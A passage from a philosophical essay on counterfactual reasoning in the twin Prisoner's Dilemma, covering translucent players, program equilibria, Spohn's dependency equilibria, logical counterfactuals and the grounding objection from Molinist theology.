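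Ann is certain that she will never receive the $1,001,000 in the first calculation, just as Suzie is certain that she will never win the $10. A causal decision theorist can again answer that Ann's certainty is about which outcomes will occur, not about what would have happened if she had broken the pattern.

### Evidence between independent choices

Game theorists usually assume that players choose independently, but it is easy to infer too much from this. Stalnaker (1996), in *Knowledge, Belief and Counterfactual Reasoning in Games*, discusses a common definition of a rationalizable strategy, roughly one that a player could defend with reasonable beliefs about the others. Under this definition, when there are more than two players, no player may treat one opponent's choice as evidence about another's. Stalnaker thinks one could justify this as a general rule only by confusing causal with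 evidential reasoning. The rules of the game ensure that one player's choice can't influence another's, but they don't determine what a third player may infer. He credits the point to Skyrms. If Carol is playing against both twins and learns that Ann cooperated, she should expect Beth to have cooperated as well.

Stalnaker's point concerns an observer like Carol, not Ann herself. Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus, in *Dependency Equilibria*, apply it to a player's beliefs about her own act. They call it a fallacy to infer that two choices are probabilistically independent because neither causes the other. They think people often have good reason to expect others to choose as they themselves do.

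A causal decision theorist can agree with all of this. The argument shows that Ann can reasonably be sure of the indicatives "if I cooperate, Beth cooperated" and "if I defect, Beth defected", but it leaves open whether she should act on them.

### Players who can see through each other

Some game theorists have dropped the assumption that the other players' choices would stay the same if one player chose differently. Fourny (2017) illustrates the idea with the inhabitants of the planet Betazed in *Star Trek*. They read each other's minds, so when one of them changes her strategy, the other's changes at once. They have no difficulty choosing to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

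Halpern and Pass (2013), in *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, offer a more ordinary example. Each of two large firms must decide whether to sue the other. Suing brings a small reward *r*, and being sued costs a much larger amount *p*. Each discusses its decision with its board, and the decision leaks with probability *ε*. Suppose a firm expects the other to cooperate unless it learns that it is about to be sued, in which case it will sue too. Cooperating is then worth 0, and suing is worth *r* − *εp*. If the reward is $1,000, the penalty $100,000 and the chance of a leak 5 percent, suing loses $4,000 on average. Individuals may be in a similar position, since a person who plans to defect may look guilty.

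In the general model, a selection function returns the single state that would result if a player switched strategies. The function satisfies success and centering. The model uses imaging to determine what a player believes would happen if she switched.

They then ask which strategies are possible if each player is rational, believes that the others would still be rational if she switched strategies, believes that the others believe the same, and so on. Under "unilateral deviations", the other players' strategies and beliefs stay the same when one player switches. The possible strategies are then the familiar rationalizable ones, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma only defection qualifies. This condition is the independence premise plus the assumption that beliefs also stay fixed.

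If the selection function can do anything, far fewer strategies are excluded. A strategy is ruled out only if its best possible result is worse than the worst possible result of some alternative. The test is then repeated with the strategies that remain. In the twin case, defection survives. Cooperation does too, because it can pay as much as $1,000,000 and defecting can pay as little as $1,000.

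This weaker test still excludes some choices. In another of Halpern and Pass's games, two players each name a whole number from 1 to *k*. Both receive the smaller number, and whoever names the larger one gets an extra 0.5. Naming 1 yields at most 1, while any other number yields at least 1.5, so nobody should name 1. Once both players know this, naming 2 yields at most 2 and any higher number yields at least 2.5. Repeating this argument rules out every number below *k*, whatever each player believes about how the other would react.

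Earlier models of games also used counterfactuals. In a 2004 paper, the economist Eduardo Zambrano asked what a player would believe about the others if he deviated, and allowed those beliefs to differ from his actual ones. According to Halpern and Pass, such models still kept the other players' strategies the same in the state they selected. Halpern and Pass let those strategies change, and they judge the deviation by what the player currently believes would happen rather than by the beliefs he would have after deviating. Their reason is that a cautious player considering a reckless strategy judges it in a cautious frame of mind, and might judge it differently if he were the sort of person to adopt it.

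The stories about leaks and telepathy don't support letting Beth's act vary in the twin case. In the leak story, one firm's decision to sue can cause the other to sue, so a causal decision theorist would take that risk into account and might well cooperate. A leak can make a difference only while the other firm can still change its plan. Beth chose an hour ago, so Ann's expression now can't affect her choice.

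The formal model doesn't require any such story, because it allows players any counterfactual beliefs. It shows which beliefs would justify cooperating, but not whether Ann should hold them. Bonanno begins *Counterfactuals and the Prisoner's Dilemma* with followers of the radio preacher Harold Camping, some of whom gave up their jobs and sold their homes because he predicted the Rapture for May 21, 2011. Bonanno asks whether they acted rationally. Their acts may have fitted their beliefs, but that doesn't make the beliefs reasonable.

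In another kind of model, a player's rule can be settled while her act is still open. In a program equilibrium, an idea of the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz, each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before it chooses. One such program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both cooperate, and each can truly say, "If I had submitted something else, the other player would have defected." This conditional is true even if the other player wrote her program last week, because the program still has to run. Beth's case is different because she has already chosen, without seeing anything of Ann's.

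### Equilibria of dependent beliefs

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn has tried to show that cooperation can be rational in a Prisoner's Dilemma played once, even though neither player influences the other. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing her strategy while the others keep theirs. In Spohn's "dependency equilibrium", by contrast, a player who considers a different act also revises her expectations about the other player.

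Spohn (2007), in *Dependency Equilibria*, an earlier paper with the same main title, uses payoffs of 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, she gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose the players share these probabilities, which belong to a family of equilibria that Spohn describes:

| | Beth cooperates | Beth defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ann cooperates | 0.48 | 0.12 |
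| Ann defects | 0.12 | 0.28 |

Given that Ann cooperates, Beth cooperates with probability 0.48 ÷ 0.60 = 0.8, so cooperating is worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. Given that Ann defects, Beth cooperates with probability 0.12 ÷ 0.40 = 0.3, so defecting is worth 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.6. The same holds for Beth. Neither player can expect more by switching, so this is a dependency equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, every act with positive probability must have the highest expected payoff, calculated with the probabilities conditional on that act.

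By this standard, Ann's beliefs are not in equilibrium if she is certain that she and Beth will choose alike. Cooperating is then worth 2 to her and defecting is worth 1, so she shouldn't still give defection a credence of 0.4.

Mutual cooperation is also an equilibrium, but showing this takes an extra step because, if both players are certain to cooperate, Ann's probability of defecting is zero and probabilities conditional on her defecting are undefined. Spohn therefore considers distributions that approach certainty. For example, suppose both cooperate with probability 0.99, both defect with probability 0.0098, and each of the two mismatches has probability 0.0001. Cooperating is then worth almost exactly 2, and defecting about 1.02. As the probability of defection shrinks further in the same pattern, these values approach 2 and 1.

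The definition requires only that some series of distributions give this result. In a different series, Beth might nearly always cooperate on the rare occasions when Ann defects, so defecting would be worth almost 3. So when mutual cooperation is an equilibrium in Spohn's theory, the players can consistently have beliefs that make cooperation the better choice, but they need not have those beliefs. Mutual defection is also a dependency equilibrium, as every Nash equilibrium is.

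Spohn contrasts his idea with Aumann's correlated equilibrium, in which a mediator picks a pair of acts at random and tells each player only her own part. The pair is in equilibrium if no player expects to gain by disobeying. A player who considers disobeying keeps the same expectations about the other player's act. If the mediator tells Ann to cooperate, she gains 1 by defecting whatever Beth's instructions are, so only mutual defection is a correlated equilibrium. Correlation between the players' acts can support cooperation only if Ann assumes that it would still hold if she defected.

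Dependency equilibria seem to need a causal loop, in which Ann's choice affects Beth's and Beth's affects Ann's, and Spohn dismissed the idea for this reason when he first had it in 1982. He later defended it with the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's principle that if two things are correlated and neither affects the other, they have a common cause. Spohn and colleagues suggest that the prisoners in the original story, who have committed many crimes together, had beliefs and desires that became entangled long before the police separated them.

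Causal decision theorists accept that two acts can have a common cause, but reply that when Ann chooses, she should treat her act as an intervention that leaves its usual causes unchanged, as in Pearl's models. Spohn (2003), in *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situations*, answers with a model that also includes the agent's decision situation, meaning the beliefs and desires that lead to her act. That situation can have effects besides the act, and if the model omits it, the act itself seems to cause them. Spohn used this approach to argue for taking one box in Newcomb's problem, after defending two boxes for many years.

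The approach gives Ann a reason to want a cooperative frame of mind while it can still affect Beth, but less clearly a reason to cooperate once Beth has chosen. Spohn writes that the players are free to break the entanglement, in which case they defect. But Ann can break it only on her own side. If she does so after Beth has cooperated, she has to ask whether Beth would still have cooperated, and she can't tell from the common cause. The same problem arose with the gene in the smoking story.

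A quicker argument for cooperation uses what the philosopher Lawrence Davis called the mirror principle, that people in the same decision situation act in the same way. The only possible outcomes are then mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and mutual cooperation is better. Spohn agrees with the conclusion but finds the argument too quick, because it doesn't explain why rational players would cooperate, and mutual defection also satisfies the principle. The argument also works only for symmetric games. *Entangled Equilibria and the Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* sketches an equilibrium idea close to Spohn's, in which twins cooperate because each believes the other is similar, without either having to predict the other.

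The word "possible" matters in Davis's argument, as it did in Craig's argument about a divine predictor. When similar people make the same choice, they usually only happen to do so. A world where Ann and Beth choose differently is therefore still possible, even if Ann is certain they will choose alike.

### Two messages about one choice

The essay *Logical Counterfactuals & the Cooperation Game* uses a simple game to argue that what an agent should hold fixed depends on what she knows. Two players each choose A or B. Each gets 10 if both choose A, and nothing otherwise. The first player is going to choose A. Before the second player chooses, she hears either "she will choose A" or "she will choose as you do". The second player chooses A whichever message she hears, so both messages are true.

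The physical situation is the same in both cases, but it seems natural to treat the first player's choice as fixed after the message "she will choose A" and to let it vary after "she will choose as you do". The essay concludes that such conditionals are about the agent's knowledge and not about the world itself.

The game doesn't quite establish this, because someone who always holds the first player's choice fixed will give the same advice. After hearing "she will choose as you do", the second player may not know what the first will choose. If her credence that the first will choose A is *q*, choosing A is worth 10*q* and choosing B is worth nothing, so she should choose A. On this view, the messages give her different credences about a single fixed choice, and the first player would have chosen A even if the second had chosen B, whichever message the second player heard.

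The essay's conclusion fits indicatives better. The second player can accept "if I choose B, so will she" after "she will choose as you do", but not after "she will choose A". Similarly, each of the two accomplices in the poker game had good grounds for a conditional that the other would reject.

The messages conflict more sharply if the second player hears both. She then knows that the first player will choose A and that they will choose alike, so she knows that she will choose A too. The essay calls this case trivial, since only one choice fits what she has been told. But to work out what would happen if she chose B, she has to give up one of the messages. She can keep "she will choose A" and suppose that their choices would not have matched, or keep "she will choose as you do" and suppose that the first player would have chosen B.

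Ann is in this position if she knows both what Beth did and that their choices always match. She has to decide which of these facts would still hold if she acted differently, and she can't settle that by learning more about what actually happened, because she already knows all she needs to about it.

### What could make the conditional true if Beth chose freely

Theologians have long argued about what free agents would do in situations that never arise. The sixteenth-century Jesuit Luis de Molina held that God knows this about every possible free creature, and philosophers now call the relevant conditionals counterfactuals of freedom. In a standard example from the Bible, David asks God whether Saul will attack the town of Keilah if David stays there, and God says that he will. David leaves, and Saul never attacks. In the 1970s, the philosopher Robert Adams asked what could make it true that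 Saul would have attacked. No actual attack makes it true, because there wasn't one. Saul's character and plans may have made an attack likely, but if he was free, they didn't guarantee it. They seem to support only "Saul would probably have attacked". This is known as the grounding objection.

One reply is that, by conditional excluded middle, either Saul would have attacked if David had stayed or he would not have, so one of these conditionals must be true even if we can't point to anything that makes it true. Halpern and Pass rely on a related assumption when they let their selection function return a single state. They suggest that a rich enough description of the players would settle how everyone would respond. But this is harder to believe if the responses are undetermined. And on the supervaluationist view, neither conditional need be determinately true. Even if one of them is, no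 one can learn which from conditional excluded middle alone, so it can't make Ann certain what Beth would do.

The objection affects the two readings of Ann's conditional differently. Unlike Saul, who never got to make the choice in question, Beth has made hers. If she freely cooperated and Ann had no influence on her, her choice can make it true that she would still have cooperated if Ann had defected. In the same way, the actual toss makes it true that the coin would still have landed heads if Ann had ordered tea. The other reading requires that Beth cooperated but would have defected if Ann had. Beth's actual choice can't make this true, and Ann has no influence that could. Earlier causes that left Beth's choice open can make it likely that she would have defected, but they can't guarantee it.

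Something else would have to guarantee that the twins' choices match. For functional decision theorists, it is the procedure both twins carry out, but then that procedure determines Beth's choice, which is no longer undetermined in every sense. A law of nature could also guarantee the match. Physicists can prepare pairs of particles whose measurements always agree, and on the usual interpretation of quantum mechanics nothing determines the results beforehand. Spohn and colleagues mention such pairs as an apparent exception to Reichenbach's principle, and add that they don't have quantum theory in mind when they call beliefs "entangled". If a similar law connected Ann and Beth, Ann could be sure that if she had defected, Beth would have too. But the story of the twins includes no such law, only two people who reason in the same way.

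Evidential decision theorists can avoid the problem because they don't need a true conditional. Ann's conditional probabilities come from her beliefs about herself and Beth, and she can be certain that their choices match without any view about what Beth would have done had Ann chosen differently. The grounding objection therefore applies to people who use a counterfactual about Beth to argue for cooperation and also hold that Beth's choice was undetermined.
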